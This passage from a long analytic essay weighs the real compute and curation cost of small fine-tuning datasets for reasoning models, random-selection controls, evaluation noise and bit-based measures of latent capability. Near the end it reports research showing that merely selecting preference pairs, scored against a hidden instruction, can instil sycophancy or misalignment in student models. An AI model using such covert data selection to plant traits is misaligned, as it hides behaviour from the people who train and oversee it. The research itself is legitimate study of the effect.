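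Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. They selected 1,389 of 8,523 mathematics problems and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. It averaged 58.1% on three tests, compared with 57.0% for the same model trained on all 8,523.

To choose the problems, they first trained on the full set and recorded the average reward for each problem in each pass. They then scored each problem i by how closely its rewards r followed the average for all problems:

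sᵢ = 1 − Σ (rᵢ − r_avg)² / Σ (1 − r_avg)²

Both sums run over the passes, and a problem entered the final set if its score exceeded 0.6. The selection instructions in GAIR-NLP's code repository, *LIMR* (2025), therefore start with reinforcement learning on the full dataset. The selection script reads up to 21 passes, which would take about 1.4 million attempts at eight per problem.

If the final run made as many passes over its data as the selection run, selection took 6.1 times as much computation as training on the selected problems (8,523/1,389), and the two runs together took 16% more than training on the full set alone. Li and colleagues write that more selective use of data could dramatically reduce the computation needed for reinforcement learning. That is true for later runs that reuse the selected problems, since the repository marks the selection step as optional, but not when the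 selection is first made.

### One example and two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH500 test from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single mathematics problem. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included that one gave the same score.

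They found the example by a method much like LIMR's. They drew the 1,209 problems at random from a larger collection, trained the model on all of them for 500 steps, and ranked them by how much the model's success rate on each varied during training. The top-ranked problem asks for the speed of the wind that exerts a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do nearly all of it, and the recorded answer of 12.8 is slightly wrong, since it should be about 12.7. They also tried 13 other problems one at a time, and the one ranked 13th worked about as well.

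Each training step used 1,024 attempts. The team filled a batch with 128 copies of the same problem and sampled eight responses for each copy. The 500-step selection run therefore took 512,000 attempts. The run on the sail problem reached its best MATH500 score, 74.0%, at step 1,860, after 1.9 million attempts. The run on the 13th-ranked problem peaked at step 1,940, after nearly 2 million attempts.

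Here selection took only about a quarter as much compute as the final run. The example count is misleading because it doesn't show how large the final run was. With 1,209 problems, the model reached its best score of 75.2% at step 1,160. Reducing the dataset to a single problem increased the number of attempts by 60%. In supervised fine-tuning, fewer examples mean less training if the number of passes stays the same, but in this kind of reinforcement learning, the compute depends on the number of steps and attempts, not the number of distinct problems.

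Wang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 3,072 tokens. If responses averaged 500 tokens, the model generated and was trained on about 950 million tokens in the run on the sail problem, which took about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in total. This is more than twice the compute used in the final run on s1K, which had a thousand times as many examples and a model about 20 times as large.

Reporting a dataset as one example can also leave out the work of making that example. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports broad gains in scientific reasoning from a single mathematics problem, and larger gains from a synthetic problem engineered to combine several disciplines. An account of the curation effort should include the time spent designing the synthetic problem as well as the attempts.

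The full account can also make a result look less compute-intensive than its headline run. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time, nearly every problem improved its score by about 28 points or more. The two exceptions, one with a wrong answer and one that was too hard, rarely or never produced a reward. So a team could skip the selection run and pick almost any problem the model can sometimes solve. With one such problem, the model reached 64.0% after 20 steps, or 20,480 attempts, about 1% of the number behind the best result. Part of these gains came from the model learning the expected answer format, which may be why they arrived so quickly.

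## Testing whether the curation was needed

The work a team put into curating a dataset may greatly exceed what the result required. The s1K team made at least 289,849 model calls to arrive at 1,000 examples. If a random thousand would have produced an equally good model, nearly all of those calls were unnecessary. The team's effort is therefore only an upper bound on the effort needed.

A control subset can lower the bound. It is the same size as the published set and chosen from the same pool, but by a rule that takes almost no effort, such as random selection. If a model trained on the control does as well as the published one, the bound drops to the effort of selecting the control. If it does worse, the bound stays where it was. This does not prove that the laborious filtering was necessary, because an untried rule might work as well with less effort.

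The bound also applies only to the score that the control reaches. If a control achieves half the gain, it shows that this much improvement requires little curation effort, but not how much effort the rest requires.

### Setting up the comparison

A sound test takes six steps:

1. Draw at least three random sets of the same size as the curated one.
2. Add a second cheap rule, such as taking the longest examples.
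3. Train the same starting model on every set with the same settings, and repeat each run with several seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices).
4. Train on the full pool too, if the budget allows.
5. Test all these models and the untuned one with the same software, prompts and length limits.
6. Work out how much of the gain the control delivers:

share = (control − untuned) / (curated − untuned)

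The control's score should be the average over all random draws. Picking the best of twenty draws is a search, so the reported effort should include all twenty training runs.

Two sets with the same number of examples can differ in how much text they contain. The examples in s1K are longer than the pool's average, so part of any advantage over a random set may come from training on more text. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of models that use tools while reasoning, controls for this by giving every set the same token budget. It adds a second random control that approximately matches the selected set in its sources, tool use, number of tool calls and total length. If the matched set does as well as the selected one, the selection rule helped only by changing the mix, which a team can copy without scoring each example.

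### s1K against a random thousand

Muennighoff and colleagues ran most of this test. They trained the same model on three other sets of 1,000 examples and on the full pool:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
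| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Full pool of 59,029 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions. The models trained on the full pool and on s1K score nearly the same on all three tests, so filtering made the final training run smaller without making the model better or noticeably worse.

The random set achieved 43% of s1K's gain on AIME (10.0 of 23.3 points), 73% on MATH500 (6.6 of 9.0) and 35% on GPQA (3.0 of 8.6). Choosing the longest traces did better than s1K on GPQA, but no simpler rule came close to s1K on AIME. The paper's introduction reports a loss of around 30% on AIME from the simpler rules, but in the table they fall short by 18 points on average, or 36% of s1K's score.

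These shares are much less certain than they look. Muennighoff and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the difference between each set and s1K. The last column below converts the intervals for the random set into shares, treating s1K's own gain as exact:

| Test | Random minus s1K (points) | Share of the gain | Range of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −26.7 to −3.3 | 43% | −15% to 86% |
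| MATH500 | −4.8 to 0.0 | 73% | 47% to 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | −12.6 to 2.5 | 35% | −47% to 129% |

Only the AIME interval lies entirely below zero, and the paper cites this as a reason to be confident that the random set is worse. But AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gap between 36.7% and 50.0% is four questions. The reported interval matches what resampling the questions would produce if the s1K model solved four that the other model missed and missed none that the other solved. If two equally good models disagreed on four questions, the same model would be right on all four one time in eight, so this is weak evidence for the filtering.

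Another problem is that the untuned model's scores come from a separate table. When comparing training sets, Muennighoff and colleagues forced each model to answer after about 30,000 thinking tokens, which recovers some answers that would otherwise be lost to endless loops. They did not do this in the table with the untuned model, where s1K scores slightly lower, at 92.6 on MATH500 and 56.6 on GPQA. If the model trained on the random set lost the same amount without forced answers, its share of the gain would still be 72% on MATH500 but would drop to 26% on GPQA.

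### What a random set still costs

Muennighoff and colleagues drew their random set after Gemini had written traces for the whole pool, so random selection did not reduce the number of traces they generated. Someone starting afresh could draw the questions before generating any traces. About 87% of the s1 questions survived the API errors and format checks, so 1,000 usable traces would take roughly 1,150 requests and 4 million thinking tokens, compared with 59,029 requests and about 212 million tokens for the whole pool. Models would also not have to attempt questions, mark answers or assign labels, so the total number of model calls would fall by more than 99%.

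If a random control succeeds, therefore, most of the generation was unnecessary, as well as the filtering. Choosing the longest traces still requires generating all of them to find out which are longest. That rule takes almost no effort only when the responses already exist, as they do in many public datasets.

A random set still benefits from the work of assembling the pool it is drawn from. The s1 team inspected samples from every source and ignored datasets with problems such as poor formatting. Its random control therefore shows what the later filters added to a pool that people had already vetted. Testing the vetting would require drawing a random thousand examples from sources that nobody had checked.

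### How much of a difference is noise

A small difference in test scores between models trained on two sets can come from the choice of test questions, randomness in the models' answers, the training run, or which examples were randomly drawn. Running the test again measures only some of these.

Scores on small tests vary widely from run to run. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Their final table has lower figures for AIME 2024, about 2 to 9 points for models that solve at least a tenth of the questions. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Changing the testing software lowered the AIME score of one model trained on s1K-1.1 from 22.2 to 17.7, and changing the hardware moved another model's score by up to 8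 points. Even averaging five runs may not be enough, since *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can differ.

A team can remove most of this randomness by making the model always choose the most probable next token, but the scores then look very stable, which can mislead. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, measured standard deviations below 0.5 points across three such runs. It cautions that these figures leave out the main source of uncertainty, the choice of test questions. If a model solves half of all AIME-style questions, testing it on a random 30 gives a standard error of about 9 points. A team can reduce that error by adding questions but not by repeating runs.

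Training adds its own noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks improving the data for a model that reasons in Greek, then retrained one configuration three times with different seeds. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than every effect they had measured from changing the data or training recipe. They had also selected 15,607 of their 59,107 reasoning examples by scoring the structure of their reasoning traces. The selected set did no better than a random set of the same size, so they dropped the method's name and called it "Subset".

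They give a formula for the number of training runs needed per set to detect a true difference Δ with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their estimate of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per set, and detecting 3.2 points takes about 40. Detecting the 13.3-point AIME gap between s1K and the random set would take three runs per set at the same σ. AIME is a much smaller test, so σ is probably larger, and if it were 8 points, each set would need eight runs. Those sixteen runs, at about 7 H100-hours each, would still take less than a third of the GPU time of the single full-pool run.

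The gain from s1-style data over the untuned model holds up under repeated testing. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on s1K-1.1 (the version with traces from DeepSeek's r1) and its untuned base model, using the same software and ten runs on each AIME test. The score rose from 12.3 to 19.0 on AIME 2024 and from 7.3 to 21.0 on AIME 2025. They did not train a control model on randomly selected examples, so their result supports the benefit of training but cannot isolate the effect of curation.

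### The same comparison with a stronger teacher

In *AIR*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closest to replicating s1's control. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 random examples and on 1,000 curated ones, first with traces from Gemini and then with traces from DeepSeek-R1. Their random set with Gemini traces appears to match s1K's mix of mathematics, science and other categories.

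| Teacher | Training set | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Random | 30.0 | 20.0 | 90.4 | 51.0 |
| Gemini | s1K | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Random | 50.0 | 36.7 | 94.8 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | s1K-1.1 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |

With the stronger teacher, the random set gives 78% of the curated set's gain on AIME 2024, slightly over 100% on MATH500 and 83% on GPQA, if the untuned scores from the s1 paper apply here. The gap on AIME 2025 is still four questions. Across both AIME tests, the model trained on the random set solved 26 of 60 questions and the one trained on the curated set solved 32. Because each result comes from a single run, a moderate benefit from curation is plausible but unproven.

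Training on a random thousand questions with DeepSeek-R1 traces matches training on s1K with Gemini traces on AIME 2024 and beats it on the other three tests. For a team with a fixed budget, paying for a better teacher may be worth more than paying for better selection, and neither choice would change the example count. Random selection also makes an expensive teacher affordable, because it needs only a thousand traces. Liu and colleagues did not generate DeepSeek-R1 traces for all 59,000 questions because it would have cost too much.

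### LIMA and the longest responses

Zhou and colleagues tested their curation on a 7-billion-parameter model, smaller than the one behind their main result. They used training sets of 2,000 examples because training was more stable than with 1,000. ChatGPT graded five answers to each test prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

A model trained on Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality and style scored 0.5 points higher than one trained on unfiltered examples. It also beat a model trained on wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The paper attributes this advantage over wikiHow to the greater diversity of Stack Exchange. Increasing the number of filtered examples up to sixteenfold brought no improvement.

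These results support only filtering with simple scripts, which took little effort to run. The 200 answers that the authors wrote by hand account for most of LIMA's estimated hours, but no experiment replaced them with answers from a source that required less work.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, came closer to such a test. They took Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 examples with responses written by an OpenAI model, and kept the 1,000 with the longest responses. They compared the result with LIMA and with AlpaGasus, which keeps the Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 rates most highly. GPT-4 judged the answers:

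| Starting model | Against | Longest wins | Ties | Longest loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | LIMA | 46.3% | 25.4% | 28.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | AlpaGasus (top 1,000) | 67.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B | LIMA | 44.2% | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | LIMA | 36.2% | 19.5% | 44.3% |

A GPT-4 bias toward long answers probably doesn't explain the result by itself. The LIMA-trained model's answers averaged 212 tokens, close to the 225 for the model trained on the longest responses. When Zhao and colleagues made the AlpaGasus model write answers of similar length, the judges still preferred the model trained on the longest responses. GPT-3.5 had given most of those responses a middling 3.5 out of 5, so its ratings were a poor guide to what would train a good model.

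LIMA still won with the largest of the three starting models. With Llama-2-7B, it averaged 55.9 on a group of knowledge and reasoning tests, compared with 54.1 for the longest responses. The longest responses are a rival dataset, because they came from a different pool, but the result still lowers the bound on how much curation was needed. For a 7-billion-parameter model and open-ended requests, 200 handwritten answers were not needed, although the alternative required 52,000 machine-written answers to choose from.

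Choosing long traces has had mixed success with reasoning data. In *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from the same Qwen model as s1 and trained it on 1,000 examples with long traces. The trained model reached 95.6% on MATH and 71.1% on GPQA, well above the results for the longest-trace set in the s1 paper. They constructed their long examples with their own technique, so the two results do not test the same rule. *Select2Reason* (2025) also recommends choosing the longest traces as a rule that takes little effort, and reports that short ones can make a model worse. But *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that choosing for variety in reasoning strategies beat random choice even though the two sets had very similar lengths. Length seems to be a useful rule that takes little effort to apply, but it cannot explain everything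 that selection does.

### Whether selection methods usually beat random choice

Two studies suggested that data selection methods often do not beat random selection. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) found that several methods did worse than random selection when the datasets grew to a million examples. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, compared four selection methods in more than 60 configurations, covering four public datasets, several set sizes and four benchmarks. No method consistently beat random selection.

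Selection methods that worked in one setting often failed in a similar one. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by a company's employees, Cherry was the best method for selecting 5,000 examples and the worst for selecting 10,000. Another method, DEITA, consistently beat random selection when GPT-4 compared answers, but benchmarks meant to measure the same skill disagreed about which method was best. A team that tests a method at one size or on one benchmark may therefore learn little about how it will do elsewhere.

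Diddee and Ippolito also tested a variant of random sampling, which they call strict random, that draws only from examples none of the methods had selected. The resulting sets did worse than the others in most comparisons, so the methods were finding examples of some value. Ordinary random sets presumably contained enough of those examples to perform comparably.

They then priced each method, counting model fees or rented processors, against the cost of training on the whole dataset:

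| Dataset | AlpaGasus | Cherry | DEITA | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000) | $3.70 | $32.07 | $9.98 | $5.20 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | $12.66 | $111.15 | $33.80 | $15.60 |
| FLAN (88,000) | $21.46 | $188.20 | $57.20 | $28.60 |
| Evol (about 200,000) | $50 | $427 | $130 | $216 |

Selecting data with Cherry cost more than training on the full dataset for all four datasets, and selecting with DEITA cost more for three of them. AlpaGasus always cost less than full training, but on Alpaca its fee was still four fifths of the full training cost. Random selection cost practically nothing. The dollar amounts are out of date, but the comparison illustrates why the compute-optimal choice is often a selection rule that takes little compute.

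Newer selection methods can beat random selection, but it remains competitive. When Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from 5.8 million, random selection balanced across sources averaged 41.1. Three of the six other methods scored lower, although the best scored more than nine points higher. *InstructDiff* (2026) reports a mathematics average of 29.8 for its selection of 10,000 examples from 100,000, compared with 27.9 for random selection and 27.2 for the whole pool. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a selection found by search beat the best alternative by 0.9 to 2.9 points on three small models, and on the smallest model that alternative was a random set.

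*H-MSAE* (2026) reports the clearest recent result in favor of selection. It chose 50,000 examples from 939,000 and outperformed both random selection and the full pool at all three model sizes tested. These studies select tens of thousands of examples, so they provide little direct evidence about sets of a thousand. However, whether selection helps varies across the studies, which is a reason to run the control for each dataset instead of relying on a general rule.

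### What each result allows

If a random set does as well as the curated one, the grading passes, the hours spent on filters and the responses generated for questions outside the final thousand were unnecessary. The account should still record them as first-time cost, since the team paid for them. The necessary work was building the vetted pool, generating a thousand responses and doing the final training run, so "about a thousand examples" is a fair description of the effort.

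Finding no significant difference is not enough to show that a random set performs as well as a curated one. The GPQA interval for s1's random set includes zero, but it also includes a deficit of 12.6 points. A team should decide in advance how large a loss it would tolerate, for example two points, and exclude the filtering from the necessary effort only if the interval rules out a larger loss. None of the three s1 comparisons would pass this test with a two-point limit.

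If the random set does clearly worse, the example count alone is misleading, because most sets of that size would not have given the published result. An accurate description would be "1,000 examples selected from 59,029", along with the effort spent on selection. That effort is still an upper bound on what was needed, because a different filter may require less. Liu and colleagues selected examples by measuring how much worse a 7-billion-parameter model predicted each trace when they disabled some of the model's internal components. With Gemini traces, their set scored 50.0 on AIME 2024, 90.8 on MATH500 and 55.0 on GPQA, close to s1K on all three. Their method did not require any model to attempt questions or mark answers, but it still needed all the traces and copied s1K's proportions of each category. Two passes over the pool would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, slightly below the lowest estimate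 for s1K's attempts and marking.

When the control achieves part of the gain, the best report gives the effort and score for both the control and the curated set. For s1K with Gemini traces, the control took roughly 1,150 model calls and led to a score of 36.7% on AIME, while the curated set took at least 289,849 calls and led to 50.0%. Readers can then see what the extra effort appears to have achieved, and that the difference is four questions.

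A control result also applies only to the model and training used to obtain it. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on responses to which they assigned either high or low probability. Likely responses helped more at first, especially in the smaller models, but unlikely ones became increasingly useful to the larger models as training continued. A filter that proves unnecessary for a small model after a short run may therefore matter for a larger one, and a team that changes the model or the training should repeat the control.

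## What a full cost does and does not say about latent capability

The full account of s1K shows that its makers needed at least 289,849 model calls to arrive at 1,000 examples. It does not show whether the model they trained could already reason before it saw those examples. People use the example count to answer three different questions:

- How much effort did it take to find the examples?
- How much information did the examples add to the model?
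- How cheaply can someone else repeat the result?

Curation effort, the amount of training text, and the compute needed for fine-tuning can vary independently. A random thousand questions from the s1 pool would have taken about 1,150 calls, roughly 250 times fewer than s1K took. Yet both sets consist of long Gemini traces and differ only modestly in how much text they give the model, and fine-tuning on either takes about seven H100-hours.

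### The case for the count

Curation is a search, and most of the candidates are never used for training. The s1 team discarded 58,029 questions and trained s1-32B on the remaining thousand, so whatever fine-tuning added had to come through those thousand. On this view, the effort spent on the discarded questions shows how hard the chosen examples were to find, but has no bearing on how much information they contain.

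Publication strengthens the argument, since anyone who downloads s1K can skip the search.

LIMO provides the best experimental support. Ye and colleagues trained two 32-billion-parameter models of the same design on the same 817 examples. Qwen2.5, which had better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code, reached 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500. Its predecessor, Qwen1.5, reached 10.0% and 60.4%. The curation effort was the same for both, so the 47-point gap on AIME must come from the models. If the examples supplied the whole ability, both models should have acquired it.

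But this experiment does not show that the examples added nothing. Ye and colleagues do not report the older model's scores before training, so its gain is unknown. And a model may need a good grounding in mathematics before it can learn something new from a few hundred solutions.

### The case that the examples carried the ability in

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that reasoning was already present in their model and that fine-tuning "just activates it". They also describe the traces as distilled from Gemini, and conclude that the distillation was probably effective because s1-32B nearly matches Gemini on AIME 2024, at 56.7% against 60.0%. That gap is one question, or three without the inserted "Wait". If Gemini's ability had passed into s1-32B, we would expect their scores to be close.

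The difficulty filter makes this explanation more plausible, because it removed every question that the student could already solve. At least 616 of the 1,000 examples therefore show a stronger model working on a problem that the student had failed. If traces can teach a model to do something it could not do before, these are the most likely to do so.

The quality of the solutions also matters. Ye and colleagues trained on solutions of five quality levels to the same 500 LIMO problems. Training on the best solutions gave scores about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH500 than training on the worst. Liu and colleagues' random sets likewise worked much better with DeepSeek-R1's traces than with Gemini's. If the examples only switched on an ability the model already had, it is not obvious why a better teacher would help so much.

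### Which explanation fits s1 and LIMO better

Several results suggest that a better teacher might help by demonstrating a better way of working, such as checking each step and going back after a mistake, without supplying mathematics the student lacks.

Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 500 problems from the two easiest levels of MATH, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The untuned model scored 79.4% on MATH500, which covers all levels, so it could presumably solve most of these easy problems already. Training on them still appears to have raised its AIME score from 16.5% to between 35% and 44%. (The range is wide because Ye and colleagues report that harder problems brought a 16% improvement, to 51.5%, without making clear whether they mean percentage points.) The easy problems can hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, but they could have taught it to work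 in R1's long, self-checking style.

An experiment in the s1 paper shows how much such habits can matter. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model on complete examples and another on examples cut off at 4,096 tokens, which truncated 74% of them. The model trained on complete examples scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, and the other scored 30.0%. They explain that the second model's training data included fewer traces that ended in an answer. At test time, it used three times as many thinking tokens as the first. On the easier MATH500, the two models scored within a point of each other. Truncation removes mathematics as well as endings, but this result suggests that training a model to stop and answer may add many points on AIME.

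Wang and colleagues doubled a small Qwen model's score on MATH500 by using reinforcement learning on a single problem. The training relied on the model's own attempts and a check of the final answer, without any teacher traces, so the ability must have been largely within the model's reach already.

One result is some evidence against latent ability. Muennighoff and colleagues had the untuned Qwen model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still did worse than s1-32B. The right answers may have been among the less common ones, so a fairer test would check whether any of the 64 answers was right.

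The student probably had most of the mathematics, and the teacher supplied a way of using it. It is less clear whether the student could have found that way without a teacher. The direct test would be to train the student on its own correct traces. The s1 comparisons of training sets don't test this, because they vary the choice of questions but Gemini wrote every trace. The filter also makes the test harder, because it kept questions the student had failed, each of which would need many attempts. LIMO's candidate solutions included some by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself and by variants trained on its own outputs, so an easier check would be to count how many of the final 817 came from these.

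### Measuring information by the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring superficiality in bits, which puts example counts, adapter sizes and prompts on one scale. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to that model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights, and P_θ is a program P that can use those weights. If a very short program is enough to reach the target score, the model must already contain nearly everything the task requires.

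In practice, they write Python programs and add up the bits of the script and any files it loads. They try three kinds of program:

| How the program adapts the model | What it contains besides the script | How they count the bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes it on examples | The training examples, compressed | By how poorly the model predicts the text |
| Adds an adapter (a small set of extra weights) | The trained weights | 16 per weight, or fewer where training also sets the precision |
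| Puts a prompt before each question | The prompt, compressed | By how poorly the model predicts the text |

The compression uses the model's predictions. A token to which the model assigns a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token assigned one in a thousand takes about ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to the program's length, even when the text is long.

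A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph) was enough for Olmo3-32B to reach 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. The paper does not specify what kind of program the Olmo3-32B program was, but most of the shortest programs used prompts. If this one did, the script took 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt took 654.

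These lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program does not exist. A short program is therefore good evidence that the model needed little, but a long one may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one. The result also concerns primary-school problems. A program of 151 kilobytes, about 280 times as long, reached only 78.4%, and much larger ones did not do substantially better.

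Program length also depends on which resources count toward it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not count Python libraries, and they acknowledge that one could abuse this rule by putting the whole program into a library. A published dataset raises the same issue. The program only has to load s1K and start training if the dataset does not count, but otherwise it must contain all the traces.

The starting model makes a similar difference. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, but after its makers post-trained it, anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. The post-training used about 180 gigabytes of data, including problems from GSM8K's training set. None of that data counts toward the length of a program that starts from the post-trained model.

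### A short program can take a long search

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the finished program and "not the size of the procedure generating it". That is right for a measure of information, but it means that program length does not measure effort. To find short fine-tuning programs, they tried 13 subset sizes with two learning rates each, or 26 training runs for each model and task. For their instruction-following task, they had a 32-billion-parameter model write ten solutions to each of 15,000 prompts and kept 37,000 of the 150,000, but generating the other solutions adds nothing to the length of a program that contains only eight of them.

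In a more extreme case, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026) shifted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's weights along fixed directions and trained only the 13 numbers that controlled the shifts. The model's GSM8K score rose from 76% to 91%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take 208 bits, not counting the code that applies them.

Finding those 208 bits took reinforcement learning on 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, or 90,000 attempts per run. For each adapter size, Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, for a total of 21 runs and nearly 1.9 million attempts. Each attempt produced at most one bit of feedback (right or wrong), so a single run could supply over 400 times as many bits as the adapter could store.

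The 15-point gain probably overstates the effect of the 13 numbers. Elsewhere, the paper lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untuned model, taken from another team's tests, so part of the gain may come from a mismatch in answer format. Morris and colleagues also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. But the 13 numbers also raised the MATH500 score from 64.6% to 74.6%, so the effect is not confined to GSM8K, the easier test.

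*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Results like this make it more plausible that fine-tuning often needs to add very little, though what it needs to add may still be hard to find.

The search can also be slow. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have sometimes brought out latent abilities in models long after the models' release.

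### How much the choice of examples can carry

The choice of examples is itself a message to the model, and it has a maximum size. Suppose the pool of 59,029 questions and traces is already public. A program that recreates s1K then only has to specify which 1,000 items to take. The number of bits this needs is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets:

log₂ C(59,029, 1,000) ≈ 7,300 bits

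C is the number of ways to choose 1,000 items from 59,029, so the selection can convey at most about 7.3 bits per selected example, or 913 bytes in total. This limit covers all the filters together, because the model sees only the final set. It assumes that training shuffles the examples. A team that also chose their order could convey up to 8,500 bits more.

If the s1K data carried Gemini's ability into the student, the reasoning traces could hold far more of it than the choice of examples could. The vertical axis of the s1 paper's training-loss chart is labeled only up to 0.4, which corresponds to about 0.6 bits per token. At 0.2 to 1 bit per token, the 4.7 million tokens of s1K take 0.9 to 4.7 million bits to encode, which is 130 to 640 times the information that the choice of examples could carry at most.

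Size alone doesn't rule out that a 7,300-bit choice of examples carries something important, since 4,358 bits were enough to bring Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. The comparison is loose because the model and the test are different, and a selector would need to know how each choice affects the trained model to use all 7,300 bits.

Doubling the pool doubles the grading work but adds only about one bit of information per selected example. The possible pools for LIMO range from 913,000 to 30 million problems. Across that range, the work of the first filter grows 33-fold, while the maximum information in the choice of 817 examples rises from about 9,400 bits to 13,600.

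Most selections carry much less than the ceiling, because a short rule can reproduce them. If each item in the pool is a piece of text, a single Python expression picks the 1,000 longest:

`sorted(pool,key=len)[-1000:]`

It has 28 characters, or 224 bits. A randomly chosen set carries no information about the task. Listing a particular random set still takes 7,300 bits, but any other would work equally well on average.

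The script that chose s1K is longer but still short. A compact version might take 400 to 600 characters, or 3,200 to 4,800 bits, and most of that would be bookkeeping.

The rule also depends on judgements by the two Qwen models and Claude, which could carry information of their own. But one of the Qwen models was the student, and Claude's marks and subject labels seem unlikely to convey much mathematical skill. The random set also produced some of s1K's gain without any of this selection. Any new skill the student gained from s1K is therefore much more likely to have come from the traces than from the choice of examples. A person who picks examples by a sense of quality that no short rule captures could convey more through that choice.

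### When selection alone changes behavior

Selection alone can change how a model behaves. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* points to experiments in which datasets transmit signals that nobody can see in any single example. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a case that involves no new text. Its starting point was 740,000 existing pairs of responses, each with one response marked as better. A 1-billion-parameter model scored every pair by how much a hidden instruction, for instance to be sycophantic, increased its preference for the better response:

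w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse responses, and s is the hidden instruction. Different student models trained on a selected set of 25,000 pairs showed more of the trait the instruction called for, either sycophancy or misalignment, than they did before training or after training on a random subset.

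Specifying the choice of pairs takes at most about 158,000 bits, but the scoring formula, the small model and the hidden instruction are enough to reproduce it. A few words of instruction can therefore reach a student model through the choice of pairs alone.

Inducing sycophancy through selection does not show that selection can teach a model to solve olympiad problems, because most models can already be sycophantic. Lecture notes from MIT interpret such experiments as eliciting or amplifying tendencies the model already had, rather than transmitting entirely new information. The small number of bits involved fits this interpretation. Selection seems well suited to steering a model toward some of its existing behaviors, but there is much less evidence that it can supply a missing skill.

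### Bits supplied and bits absorbed

A dataset may contain millions of bits that the model does not retain in any useful form. Donoway and colleagues therefore measure how much a model absorbs. Their excess description length (EDL) adds up the model's loss on each example just before it trains on that example, then subtracts the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of new ones:

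EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

If the labels are random, the useful information is close to zero however long the training takes, because the model learns nothing that helps with new examples. Effort can therefore be high when there is almost no useful information, as well as when a few bits are enough.

The measure can also distinguish elicitation from teaching. As the dataset grows, the information absorbed per example falls from the start if training elicits an ability, but may rise first if training teaches one, because the model must learn several pieces before they work together. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model multiplication beforehand turned a later task from teaching into elicitation and cut the information needed for that task by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports the same two patterns across several model families and kinds of task, and finds that a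 few bits in a single example can sometimes unlock much of a model's best performance.

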